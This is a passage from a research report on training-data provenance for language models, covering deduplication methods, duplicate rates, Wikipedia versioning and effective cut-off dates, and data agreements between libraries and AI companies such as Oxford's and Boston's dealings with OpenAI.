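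MinHash finds texts that are similar, even if they aren't identical. It first breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The Jaccard similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. If each has 1,000 distinct sequences and they share 900, the two combined have 1,100, so *s* is 900/1,100, or about 0.82.

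Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long, so MinHash estimates *s* from short signatures. A hash function gives each sequence an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number. If that sequence is one of the shared ones, both documents have the same minimum, and otherwise they don't. The probability that the minimums match is therefore *s*. Repeating this with, say, 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers.

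The program then divides the signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers each and compares two documents only if they agree on at least one whole band. They agree on a given band with probability *s*^*r*, so the probability that they agree on at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. With 20 bands of 5 and *s* = 0.8, a band matches with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.328. All 20 bands fail to match with probability 0.672^20, or about 0.0004, so the program compares the pair with probability 0.9996. At *s* = 0.4, a band matches only about 1% of the time, and the program compares the pair with probability 0.19.

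These settings vary widely between projects. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used 8 bands of 8 on a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918, most of it scanned periodicals. The formula gives these probabilities of catching a pair:

| Settings | *s* = 0.4 | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 20 bands of 5 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.9996 |
| Lee and colleagues, 450 bands of 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.995 |
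| FineWeb and FineWeb2, 14 bands of 8 | 0.009 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Kocur, 8 bands of 8 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

Many projects then check the matching pairs more exactly. Lee and colleagues, for example, counted a pair as duplicates only if turning one text into the other took few enough edits.

Simhash, which the Harvard team used, turns each text into a row of bits called a fingerprint. It first hashes every short sequence of characters in the text to a row of zeros and ones. Each bit of the fingerprint is then set to whichever value is more common in that position across all the hashes. Changing a few words rarely alters the majority in many positions, so similar texts have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits.

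### Duplicates in the Harvard books

For the 2025 release, Cargnelutti and colleagues computed a Simhash fingerprint for each volume from sequences of seven characters and grouped the volumes with identical fingerprints. They rejected matches between volumes that were in different languages or whose lengths, excluding spaces and line breaks, differed by 15% or more. Two editions counted as duplicates if their text was nearly identical.

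In the collection, 73,797 volumes were found to have at least one near-duplicate. Keeping one from each group would leave 32,431 distinct texts, so a user could set aside 41,366 volumes, which is 3.84% of the collection, or 4.1% if catalogue records without text are excluded. In a manual check of 100 random groups, 97% were correct, but the check didn't measure how many duplicates the method missed. It probably missed a fair number, because it only matched identical fingerprints and two scans of the same book rarely have the same OCR errors.

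The team kept all of these volumes and listed the barcodes of likely duplicates in the dataset, so users can decide whether to remove them. Someone training a general model can drop the extra copies with one filter. A historian studying which books publishers reprinted needs every copy, and someone correcting OCR errors can compare two scans of the same page.

Lowry-Duda and colleagues repeated the search on paragraphs in 2026. They gave each paragraph a 128-bit fingerprint and counted two paragraphs as a match if their fingerprints differed by at most five bits. The 1.39 billion paragraphs formed about a billion billion possible pairs. To avoid comparing them all, the researchers divided each fingerprint into six bands. Five differing bits can fall in at most five bands, so matching fingerprints must be identical in at least one, and the program only had to compare paragraphs whose fingerprints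 had a band in common.

About 124 million paragraphs, or 8.9%, had a duplicate, and 56.8% of the books contained at least one. Nearly all the groups of duplicates (96.2%) spanned more than one book. Lowry-Duda and colleagues marked these paragraphs but left them in place, because deleting them would leave gaps in the books. Many are quotations. Of the longer duplicated paragraphs in Latin, 39% are in books mainly in another language, often works of scholarship. The dataset also includes a plain version with one copy of each paragraph, for users who don't need this detail.

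The team did delete repeats that nobody was likely to want. They removed nearly two million pages that appeared more than once within a volume, mostly because someone had scanned the page twice. The *Memoir of Isaac Richardson* shrank from 692 pages to 132. The largest group of duplicated paragraphs consisted of copies of a notice about library fines of five cents a day. The team deleted that group and a second one with much the same wording, about 40,000 copies in all.

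The paragraph search probably undercounts duplicates too. It found only 24 books with 98% or more of their paragraphs duplicated, although the earlier search found tens of thousands of volumes with a near-identical copy. This is likely because the median paragraph has only 435 characters, so a few OCR errors can change more than five bits, and because software may divide two scans of the same book into different paragraphs.

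### Comparison with web corpora

Published duplicate rates are hard to compare because some include every document that has a copy, while others include only the extra copies a developer could delete. The table separates the two kinds of rate where the sources allow it. It includes *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web pages, and the web text described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model.

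| Text | Share with a copy | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard books, by volume with text | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Harvard books, by paragraph | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| Polish print (Kocur) | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| Wikipedia articles (Lee and colleagues) | 0.39% | not given |
| C4 pages (Lee and colleagues) | 3.04% | not given |
| RealNews articles (Lee and colleagues) | 13.63% | not given |
| *SomaliWeb v1* pages | 18.2% | 10.6% |
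| *Olmo 3* pages, after exact deduplication | not given | 23% |

These figures show more duplicates in the Harvard books than in C4, but the comparison is unreliable. C4's makers had already removed repeated passages, and Lee and colleagues used a different method and threshold. An average Harvard volume also has about 250,000 tokens, compared with 486 for an average C4 page, and can contain a lot of repeated text without counting as a duplicate.

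The figures for Wikipedia, C4 and RealNews make a fairer comparison, since Lee and colleagues used the same method for all three. Wikipedia had by far the fewest near-duplicates, although its text had been deduplicated the least beforehand. This is as expected, since an encyclopedia tries to have one article per subject. RealNews had the most, because many news sites publish the same agency story. The type of collection therefore seems to matter more than whether an institution supplied it. A publisher's archive full of agency reports could easily have more duplicates than a cleaned web corpus.

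Raw crawl data contains far more duplicates than any of these. In *Olmo 3*, exact hashing alone removed 66% of the documents. *CCAligned* (2019) combined 68 Common Crawl snapshots and kept one page per web address, which reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion. Much of the duplication in raw crawls therefore comes from fetching the same addresses repeatedly. A partner's collection avoids this problem, but developers can also fix it easily without a partner.

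### Copies that remain in the scraped data

Licensing a good copy of a text does not remove the bad copies a developer already has. In *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018) found 1.6 million cases of reused Wikipedia text on other sites in just a sample of Common Crawl. A developer who buys Wikipedia's feed still has these passages in its scraped data. Similarly, if one newspaper licenses its archive, other papers' versions of the same agency story remain. Lee and colleagues give an example of two such reports that differ only at the start, where one has "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)".

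Different partners' collections also overlap. The Common Pile includes books from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, the Library of Congress, Project Gutenberg and HathiTrust's member libraries, and several of these could easily hold the same title. Kocur found the same scan uploaded three times, and the same newspaper issues catalogued under identifiers from several digital libraries.

OCR makes such copies hard to detect. Suppose two libraries scan the same edition and the software misreads one word in 85 in each scan, at random. A five-word sequence matches only if all five words are correct in both scans, which happens about 89% of the time. This alone lowers the Jaccard similarity to 0.8. In a hand-corrected sample of Kocur's legible text, 0.68% of characters were wrong. Spread evenly over six-letter words, that is an error in about one word in 25, which would lower the similarity to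 0.5. His settings would catch such a pair only about 3% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, and two scans may share some of them, so the true detection rate should be higher. But a low duplicate rate in scanned text may mean only that the method missed the duplicates.

Kocur says his rate is a lower bound, and another of his tests supports this. After deduplication, he checked 2,944 documents he had set aside for testing and found that 180 of them, about 6%, had at least half their content in the training text. He also points out that MinHash can't match a clean modern transcription with an OCR scan of the same work in its old spelling.

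Translations are even harder to catch, and they may matter more as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 English texts into Chinese, French and German, then measured the direction in which training on each version would move a model's parameters. In weaker models, the directions for a text and its translation were often no more similar than those for two unrelated English texts. They became more similar in more capable models, so a translation acted more like a second copy. Harvard's collection has books in over 250 languages, so it must contain many works in both the original and translation.

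Text from a partner does help developers choose which copy to keep once a program has found a match. FineWeb keeps a random copy, and Kocur kept the longest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes ranking the sources. Its developers search for duplicates across the whole training mixture and, when two documents match, delete the one from the lower-ranked source. If a developer ranks a library or publisher first, the partner's documented copy replaces the scraped ones that the program finds.

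### Whether identifiers help

Partners' identifiers are of limited use for finding duplicates because most of them identify something other than the text. Two libraries' copies of the same edition have different barcodes. ISBNs date from around 1970, so they are useless for most of the Harvard books, and a hardback and its paperback usually have different ones. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes a medical corpus in which one document could have several DOIs, so deduplicating it also required MinHash.

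Anthologies cause a further problem because a single identifier covers several works. Harvard has three volumes containing John Galsworthy's play *The Pigeon*, which is also in an anthology of three plays. The anthology's barcode doesn't show that the play is inside. *Cleaning Dirty Books* (2021) compared the text of 96,634 HathiTrust books to find duplicates, and identified 11,382 of them as anthologies. It set these aside before grouping duplicates, because two unrelated novels that each matched the same anthology would otherwise have been grouped together.

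The shared catalogue numbers in Harvard's records, such as those from OCLC, are more promising. A developer could use them to find pairs that text matching misses, such as two badly scanned copies of the same book, and then compare those pairs more closely. But this works only between collections that have catalogue records. A copied Wikipedia article or an unlabelled novel on a personal website has no catalogue number, so a developer can find it only by comparing its text with the partner's copy.

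## Can a developer say which version of a source it used?

A developer that chooses a partner's copy of a text over a scraped one still has to know which version it has. Newspapers correct articles, publishers retract papers, and volunteers change Wikipedia constantly. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Realtime Streaming Updates* reports over 150,000 changes a day to the English edition alone. Wikipedia is a good test case because the same articles reach developers through crawls, free database dumps and a paid feed, and because it keeps an unusually complete record of its history. The software stores each saved edit as a new revision with its own number, and anyone with that number can usually look up the exact source text.

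### Crawls and free dumps

Common Crawl's index records when a page was captured but not its revision number. A researcher can usually identify the revision by checking which one was live at that time, but this works only for pages on Wikipedia itself. If another site copied an article in 2019 and a crawler visited that site in 2026, the capture time is seven years too late. Developers who rely on a crawl also aren't notified when an editor later corrects the article.

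The free dumps keep a much better record of versions. On its *Wikimedia Downloads* page, the Wikimedia Foundation publishes the source text of all its public wikis each month. One set of files contains the current text of each page, and another contains every past revision. A database query on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the foundation's engineers track their work, shows that the fields stored for each revision include its number, the previous revision's number, the time of the edit, a fingerprint of the text and whether the text is still public.

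With Wikipedia's full revision history, a developer can rebuild its text as it stood on a chosen date, even years later. Kocur describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models trained on news and reconstructed Wikipedia revisions. Each model's training text ends at a different date between 2011 and 2022, so researchers can test its forecasts on events after that date.

However, a revision number doesn't fully identify the page that readers saw. Many articles include templates, which are shared pieces of content that editors change separately. *WikiHist.html* (2020) points out that if someone has edited a template since, an old revision produces a different page today. A developer who trains on finished pages rather than source text therefore needs the date the source was converted as well as the revision number.

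### The paid feed

Wikimedia Enterprise is the foundation's commercial service for companies that use its content in bulk. Wikimedia Enterprise charges from $100,000 a year for unlimited access. It delivers articles in three ways:

- The Snapshot API supplies a whole project, such as German Wikipedia, as one compressed file. Free accounts get a new file every month, and paying customers can get one every day.
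- The On-demand API returns the current version of any article that a customer requests by name.
- The Realtime API, which only paying customers can use, streams changes as they happen or supplies them in hourly batches.

All three use the same format. A sample record for "Squirrel" in Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API* guide gives the revision number, 1358688336, and the time of the edit, 08:38:57 UTC on 10 June 2026. It also lists the editor and the licence, and includes the article as both source text and a finished page. For a single article, this gives a developer nearly all the version information it could want.

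The record for a whole snapshot is weaker. The file for English Wikipedia articles is always called "enwiki_namespace_0", and each refresh replaces the previous file. The file comes with a modification time and a version string, but the guide lists no way to request an earlier file. A developer who writes only "Wikimedia Enterprise snapshot" in a model's documentation has not identified which snapshot it used.

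Recording each article's revision number takes little storage. In September 2026, the German snapshot took up 35.5 gigabytes and held 3.2 million articles. A list of their revision numbers would fit in under 50 megabytes. The developer should compile the list after cleaning the file, because snapshots can contain a few duplicates and deleted articles.

Customers can also get articles already divided into sections, tables, references and infoboxes (the summary panels beside an article) through Structured Contents, which is still in beta. It keeps the revision number but leaves out some other fields, including the previous revision and whether editors have hidden any of the text. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* suggests looking up the missing fields through the On-demand API. But the *Getting Started* guide says this API returns the current version, so those fields may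 describe a later revision than the one in the developer's file.

### Signals about the reliability of an edit

The feed also includes "credibility signals", which help a customer judge whether to trust an edit. Signals about the editor include the account's age and number of past edits. Signals about the article include how many people watch it for changes and whether administrators have restricted editing. Machine-learning models add scores, such as the estimated probability that another editor will undo the change.

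In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, an editor with 1,632 previous edits tried to simplify one cell of the infobox in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% probability that the edit would be reversed. The edit sounds harmless, so a customer who rejected every edit scored above 50% might lose good changes along with vandalism. Wikimedia Enterprise says in *What are Credibility Signals* that the signals are not filters or rankings and don't judge accuracy.

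The scores could still be useful for pretraining. A snapshot captures each article at one moment, so it will include a few articles in a vandalised state that lasts only minutes, and a model trained on it will learn from the vandalised text instead of the corrected version. A developer could use the scores to hold back suspicious revisions, though anyone with the free full-history dump could get similar protection by choosing revisions that stood unchanged for about a week.

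### Who uses the feed, and for what

On 15 January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. They joined Google, Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media.

The announcement doesn't say which of these companies use the feed for pretraining and which use it for live answers, where software looks up an article and gives its text to the model along with the user's question. It says only that they "integrate human-governed knowledge into their platforms". The service's marketing mentions both uses.

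The feed's design suggests that live answers are a large part of the business. Second-by-second updates help a search engine or chatbot answer questions about this morning's news, but they matter much less for pretraining, which uses a corpus fixed in advance. Snapshots would suit either purpose. The list of partners is therefore weak evidence that any of these companies has a better version record for its pretraining data.

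### The version a model actually learns

A developer that recorded exactly which Wikipedia file it used may still be wrong about which version of Wikipedia its model predicts best. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dated Data*, using models whose training data was public or at least described. They collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every copy and averaged the results by month, after discarding the most extreme 5%. The month with the lowest average, whose version the model predicts best, is the model's "effective cut-off" for Wikipedia. The method doesn't require access to the training data.

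Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia. This was correct, since the Pile includes three copies of a dump from that month. The RedPajama model best matched Wikipedia from mid-2019, even though its corpus had a dump from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the open corpora for text that resembled their articles and matched each result to the nearest monthly version. In RedPajama's corpus, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. New Common Crawl snapshots contain many old copies of articles, and deduplication had missed them, sometimes because of differences as small as the citation numbers. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org but still contained copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites.

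Deduplication could make the problem worse. Removing the Pile's two extra copies of the March 2020 dump gave the older scraped copies more influence, and the effective cut-off moved earlier. A developer who wants the model to learn a partner's current version may therefore need to include that version more than once.

*Dated Data* also tested models on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month. A news article mostly stays as first published, so the training data doesn't mix old versions with new ones. The models' perplexity on these articles began to rise in early 2020, when their crawl data ended, consistent with their stated cut-off. The mismatch therefore seems to affect mainly sources that keep changing.

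### Newer tests

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (August 2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on newer models and also tried a test based on grammar. For example, they gave a model the words "In 2019 there" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "was" or "is" as the next word. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present or future tense is more probable than the past tense.

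| Model | Stated cut-off | Best-matching Wikipedia | Year implied by grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

The original article copies stop in April 2023, so the Wikipedia test could not have given the right answer for the last four models. But this explains at most eight months of a gap of more than four years. Across 13 models, the grammar test was wrong by ten months on average and the Wikipedia test by 2.7 years. A single cut-off date can't describe a model like OLMo 2 1B, which writes as though it is 2023 but best predicts the 2018 version of Wikipedia.

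Developers' stated cut-off dates are now fairly accurate for new facts. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 multiple-choice questions about each month's financial news and looked for the month in which accuracy fell to its lower level. That month matched the developer's stated cut-off for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, but came about two months later for GPT-6 Astra and four months later for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cut-off, and recommends treating the release date as the only firm limit.

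A listed cut-off can also be later than the end of a model's reliable knowledge. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge of events ended in September 2023, ten months before the cut-off the paper lists for the model. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. Giving both dates is more informative than giving one, but neither shows which version of a changing source the model learned.

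Models still have trouble with facts that have changed. In 2025, Vietnam merged many of its administrative units, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models answer questions with the old map or the new one. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 models gave only outdated answers for 89% to 100% of the questions about absorbed units. Many models that had learned about the reform still used the old map by default. The large amount of text about the old map may be the reason, but the researchers did not measure the training data.

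### Corrections, retractions and removals

Knowing which version was used matters when someone finds a fault in a source. If a journal retracts a paper or corrects a dosage in it, the paper normally keeps its DOI. A developer with only a list of DOIs therefore knows that the paper is in the corpus, but not whether its copy includes the correction. If the developer also records a version and a fingerprint for each paper, it can check its list against the publisher's notices, replace the faulty copies and work out which earlier models were trained on them.

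Revision numbers also help developers remove hidden text. Wikipedia's editors sometimes hide a revision because it reveals private information about someone. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the differences between the Realtime streaming event types* explains that subscribers receive separate notices for changed pages, deleted pages and changes in public visibility. A visibility notice refers to a specific revision, so a developer who kept revision numbers can check whether the hidden text is in the corpus and delete it before the next training run. Users of the free dumps have to wait for the next dump and look for what is missing, and the owner of a scraped copy on another site may never find out.

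Keeping an exact copy of an old corpus for future audits conflicts with these removals, because the old files still contain the private information. A manifest reduces this conflict by letting the developer delete the text but keep its revision number and fingerprint, which are enough to show later what the corpus contained.

None of this changes a model that has already finished training. The surest remedy is to correct the corpus and train again, but this is so expensive that most corrections would have to wait for the next model. In the meantime, a developer has several partial remedies:

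- **Further training.** *When to Review* (2026) describes comparing two dated Wikipedia snapshots sentence by sentence and training an existing model on the differences. For one small Llama model, the snapshots were from November 2023 and January 2024. This method needs reliable dates for both versions, and adding the new text doesn't guarantee that the model forgets the old.
- **Stating the date.** Van Adrichem and colleagues found that putting a year in a model's instructions changed the year it said it was in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its grammar in only 1.7%. In *ViAdminShift*, a date after the reform did reduce outdated answers in the four models that didn't already default to the old map, from a range of 6–70% to 0–38%.
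- **Looking up the answer.** Software can give the model the corrected article when a user asks about the subject. This works for as long as the lookup does, but the old version is still in the model's parameters.

Researchers are also working on "unlearning", which tries to remove a text's influence without retraining the whole model, but it is hard to prove that the influence is gone.

### Files that change between listing and download

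Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. The contents can change after the list's makers have checked them. A site might redesign its pages, a domain might get a new owner, or someone might replace the text to influence models trained on it. Two developers using the same list could then end up with different corpora, one of them corrupted.

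Fingerprints like the digests in Common Crawl's index protect against this. Whoever publishes the list includes a fingerprint for each file, and the developer checks each download against it. The developer should get the fingerprints from a source that an attacker couldn't also alter. The developer should also expect to lose some harmless pages, because even a changed date or advertisement changes the fingerprint.

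Wikimedia's newer dumps have this protection. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes a dated folder for each export, with a list of SHA-256 fingerprints for its files. The engineers chose SHA-256 because nobody has broken it, unlike the older MD5 and SHA-1 functions. The list appears only after the export succeeds, so its presence also shows that the set is complete. Individual revisions still have SHA-1 fingerprints, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. These can catch accidental changes but are weaker against deliberate substitution.

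A large download of a paid snapshot can fail halfway, and the daily refresh may replace the file before the developer resumes. The developer would then have the start of one version joined to the end of another. Wikimedia Enterprise tells customers to record an identifier called an ETag before they begin, check it again before they resume, and start over if it has changed.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the text is the same as before. An article that was already vandalised when someone made the list will pass every check.

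### Is a paid record any better than a free one?

The free dumps have dates, fingerprints and a full history, so arguably they already solve versioning and payment buys only speed and support. Wikimedia's statements mostly support this view. According to an early interview on itkey.media, paying customers would get the same data as everyone else through an interface built for their needs. On its pricing page, Wikimedia says it charges only for delivering the service, and it promises paying customers 99% availability and a guaranteed response time for support. Free downloads have a speed limit and allow at most three connections at once.

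This argument seems largely right for pretraining on Wikipedia. A dated dump is easier to cite than a paid snapshot because the snapshot's name never changes. Most of the extra fields, including the revert scores, also come with the free monthly snapshots.

Payment adds prompt notice of changes. A subscriber can learn within minutes that editors have hidden or deleted something, while a free user may wait a month. The delay could matter in the last weeks before a training run, or to a company that keeps a live copy for answering questions.

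The free service also comes with fewer guarantees. In January 2026, the foundation stopped its mid-month dumps without warning. One user complained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) that this had broken people's workflows, and an engineer agreed that the foundation should have announced the change first.

Old dumps may not stay online either. Researchers uploaded the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* to the research archive Dryad because the foundation was deleting dumps after about six months. A later full-history dump can replace most of what is lost, but not text that editors have since deleted or hidden. Other projects can also preserve old versions. *MegaWika 2* (2025) is a multilingual dataset built from the free dumps, and its makers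 plan to release monthly updates alongside the original data instead of overwriting it.

The argument is much weaker for other sources, because few publishers release a free, dated copy of everything they have and a history of every change. If a newspaper quietly corrects a story, a developer with last month's copy has no public list of revisions to check. A contract that required version numbers and correction notices would give the developer information it could not get by scraping.

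## What do the agreements between institutions and AI companies require?

Contracts are the obvious place to ask for version numbers and correction notices, but very few contracts between knowledge institutions and AI companies are public. Outsiders have to rely on press releases, company filings, news reports and template terms drafted by librarians. These sources usually include the names of the parties and occasionally the price, but very little about the records a developer has to keep once it has the text.

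### The survey of 73 deals

Jia and colleagues compiled their list of 73 data deals from public reports and filings dating from 2016 to 2025, and cross-checked it against other public listings. News accounts for 26 of the deals, images for 16, academic material for 15 and user-generated content for 14. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 deals, and Google, the next most frequent named buyer, in six.

Knowledge institutions play a small part in this market. Of the 15 deals in the academic group, two gave DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, access to British hospital data, and one is with the trade publisher HarperCollins. The other 12 are with scholarly publishers and societies, including four with Wiley. None of the sellers is a library, archive, museum or encyclopedia.

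Some of the 73 may not be deals. Jia and colleagues mark four as being in litigation, and three of these match lawsuits they mention elsewhere, such as the one between the *New York Times* and OpenAI. They also mark four of the 12 scholarly deals as unclear, including those of Cambridge University Press and Sage, which leaves eight that public sources confirm.

No price is public for 57 of the 73 deals. The other 16 total $677.3 million, but that combines one year of Google's payments to Reddit with all five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp. Only six deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those has a public figure, HarperCollins's $2,500 per book. The survey's table covers price, revenue sharing, recurring payment and litigation, but not metadata, corrections, deletion or audit, so it can't show whether any of the contracts deal with those.

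This matters for the survey's best-known claim, that aggregators often strip out information about creators before they sell. Jia and colleagues infer this from public reports, not from contracts. They cite the audit of fine-tuning datasets by Longpre and colleagues, which found many missing licences, a 2017 ruling by the UK's data protection regulator that patients hadn't been properly told how DeepMind would use their records, and the small number of deals that share revenue. But a publisher could pay its authors nothing and still deliver every article with its author, date and DOI. Journal articles are quite likely to keep these details, which are usually part of the file and would take extra work to remove. The claim is more plausible for a platform that sells millions of users' posts in bulk.

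Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours large, English-language and American deals, and that confidentiality kept them from publishing some terms they knew.

Their argument about incentives is more persuasive. Many deals are one-off purchases, and a creator who has been bought out has no financial reason to maintain the data's quality, update records of consent or look for misuse. The same applies to a publisher that has been paid in full and would have to pay staff to send out corrections. The survey codes only three deals as recurring, but this looks like an undercount, since Reddit's deal, worth $60 million a year, is not among them.

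Authors often know no more about these agreements than outsiders do. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2024 that academics were angry to learn that Taylor & Francis had sold access to their work without notifying them or letting them opt out. By contrast, Cambridge University Press wrote to 20,000 authors to ask them to opt in, according to a news report that Jia and colleagues cite. An author who doesn't know about a deal can't check whether the publisher delivered the corrected version of a paper or the original.

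Some publishers' arrangements may have little to do with pretraining. *Oxford University Press announces pilot integrating content with ChatGPT Edu* (Robson, 2026) describes a pilot in which students get answers informed by the press's books, journals and reference works. The service seems to look up the press's content when a student asks a question. Such a service can show the student which book it used, which a model generally can't do for a book it learned from during pretraining.

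### Oxford's dissertations

The Bodleian, Oxford University's main research library, is the best-documented case of a library supplying text directly to an AI company. On 4 March 2025, the university announced a five-year collaboration with OpenAI. Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* describes a pilot project to digitise public domain works that had not been available online, so that students and researchers anywhere could search them. The works included a collection of 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884.

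The money came through NextGenAI, an OpenAI programme that offers research institutions $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models. Bodleian Libraries lists Harvard and Boston Public Library among the other founding partners.

In September 2026, the *Guardian* reported on internal documents about the project. The News International's summary of that story, *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026), quotes one document as saying that the Bodleian material "has been used to populate the OpenAI training set". The 2025 announcement had not explicitly mentioned training. Some staff, including members of the library's governance committee, worried about the risk to its reputation.

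Oxford denied hiding this part of the deal. Its spokesperson said that the material was modest in scale and out of copyright, and that OpenAI's use of it was not exclusive. The spokesperson also said that the library had kept the right to publish the material and would begin doing so in the next few months. OpenAI's spokesperson said that a technology with more than a billion users should reflect different cultures and histories.

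News reports disagree about how much material there was. DoNews' *牛津大学允许OpenAI用博德利图书馆典籍训练AI模型*, a short article on a Chinese news site, says that by June 2025 the library had supplied 125,000 historical dissertations and 10,000 sixteenth-century ballads. The article carries a notice that an AI model wrote it. The number of dissertations is wrong, because the library's project page, *Bodleian Digitisation Research project*, gives 125,000 as the approximate number of *images* captured from them. If the images cover all 3,500 dissertations, the average is about 36 images each, which is plausible for an early dissertation.

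This supports Oxford's description of the project as modest. The Harvard books average roughly 600 tokens per page, so 125,000 similar page images would produce about 75 million tokens, or one three-thousandth of Harvard's collection. The project has also scanned 429,000 catalogue cards and thousands of books from the library's storage facility in Swindon. Even 4,000 books as long as Harvard's would add only a billion tokens. It isn't clear how much of this other material OpenAI received.

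The Bodleian's two descriptions of the dissertations also give different dates. The announcement dates them from 1498 to 1884, but the project page calls them European and American PhD theses from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The difference matters because a twentieth-century thesis could still be in copyright. One description may be inaccurate, or the project may have changed collections after the announcement. A dated list of the items would settle the question, but neither page includes one.

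Public accounts of the agreement mostly cover what the library may do with the scans. It can publish them and give them to others. The accounts don't mention which items OpenAI used, which models it trained on them, or whether it kept the library's identifiers with the text. Publishing the scans will show what the library digitised, but not whether or how OpenAI used it.

### The Bodleian's new policy

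Bodleian Libraries (2026) published an AI policy on 29 September, three days after The News International's article. The policy followed a long consultation within the university, and *AI And Open Collections*, a summary of an earlier conference talk, describes the library starting work on it. The policy was therefore probably not a quick reaction to the article.

Several of the library's commitments are directly relevant to data partnerships. It promises to give clear information about how it allows others to use its collections and metadata. It will carry out "appropriate due diligence" on significant AI partnerships and consider how they might affect its reputation. It will always prioritise the integrity and provenance of its collections when it considers using AI, and it may use technical or contractual measures to manage the risks of automated copying.

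If the library had applied the first of these commitments in March 2025, the announcement would presumably have mentioned training. But the policy sets out principles, and the library leaves the procedures to other documents. "Clear information" could mean a public list of every item supplied to a developer or a single sentence on a website. The library plans to review the policy every year, and the next partnership it announces will show more clearly than the wording does what the policy means in practice.

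### Boston's condition

When OpenAI first approached Boston Public Library, the library set the condition that anything it digitised would be for everyone, Jessica Chapel, its chief of digital and online services, said in The Star's *AI chatbots need more books* (2025). She said their interests aligned, since OpenAI wanted large amounts of training data and the library wanted large numbers of digital objects.

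Oxford's terms could have much the same effect, because its agreement is also non-exclusive and it also plans to publish. The main difference is what the public knew and when. Boston's condition was public by June 2025, while Oxford explained its terms only after a newspaper obtained internal documents. OpenAI also had Oxford's text in its training set before the library began to publish it.

Open release can achieve some of what a contract could. If a library publishes the same files it gave to a developer, anyone can check them for bad scans, duplicates and wrong dates without asking either side for permission. But Boston's condition applies only to the library's files, not to OpenAI's records, so OpenAI could still mix the text into a larger corpus, drop the identifiers and never disclose which parts it kept.

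### Terms that librarians have drafted

The most detailed public terms come from librarians trying to set rules before they negotiate. In *Protecting what remains*, Minturn reports a talk in which Leo Lo, the dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, used Oxford's agreement as an example. Lo acknowledged that it would take "forever" to digitise and transcribe such material without the AI companies' money, but he was concerned that a library can't remove its material from a trained model. In a *Library Journal* interview excerpted in beSpacific's *Archiving with AI*, he said that AI companies were approaching many large research libraries and usually offered to pay for digitisation.

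*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) sets out rules that any archive can adopt. The central rule applies when an archive's material can't later be removed from a model. Developers may then use the material only if they can trace and credit individual items in practice and the archive has an enforceable right to stop further use. The default is therefore to allow systems that look up documents on request and small models that the archive can shut down, but to refuse training of general-purpose commercial models.

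Lo defines provenance as the ability to trace a model's *output* back to the items that support it, which is a stricter definition than most people who write about training data use. A developer could list every document in its corpus and still not meet it, because a language model's answer usually reflects a huge number of documents at once. Requiring provenance in this sense therefore amounts to refusing ordinary pretraining.

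The protocol also doesn't apply to much of the text that libraries have supplied, because it doesn't directly govern public domain material unless a donor agreement, community practice or ethical restriction covers it. Oxford's dissertations and Harvard's books would probably fall outside it, although an archive could choose to apply similar rules. Lo is mainly concerned with letters and personal papers that people gave to an archive in trust, so the strictest terms cover the material developers are least likely to get.

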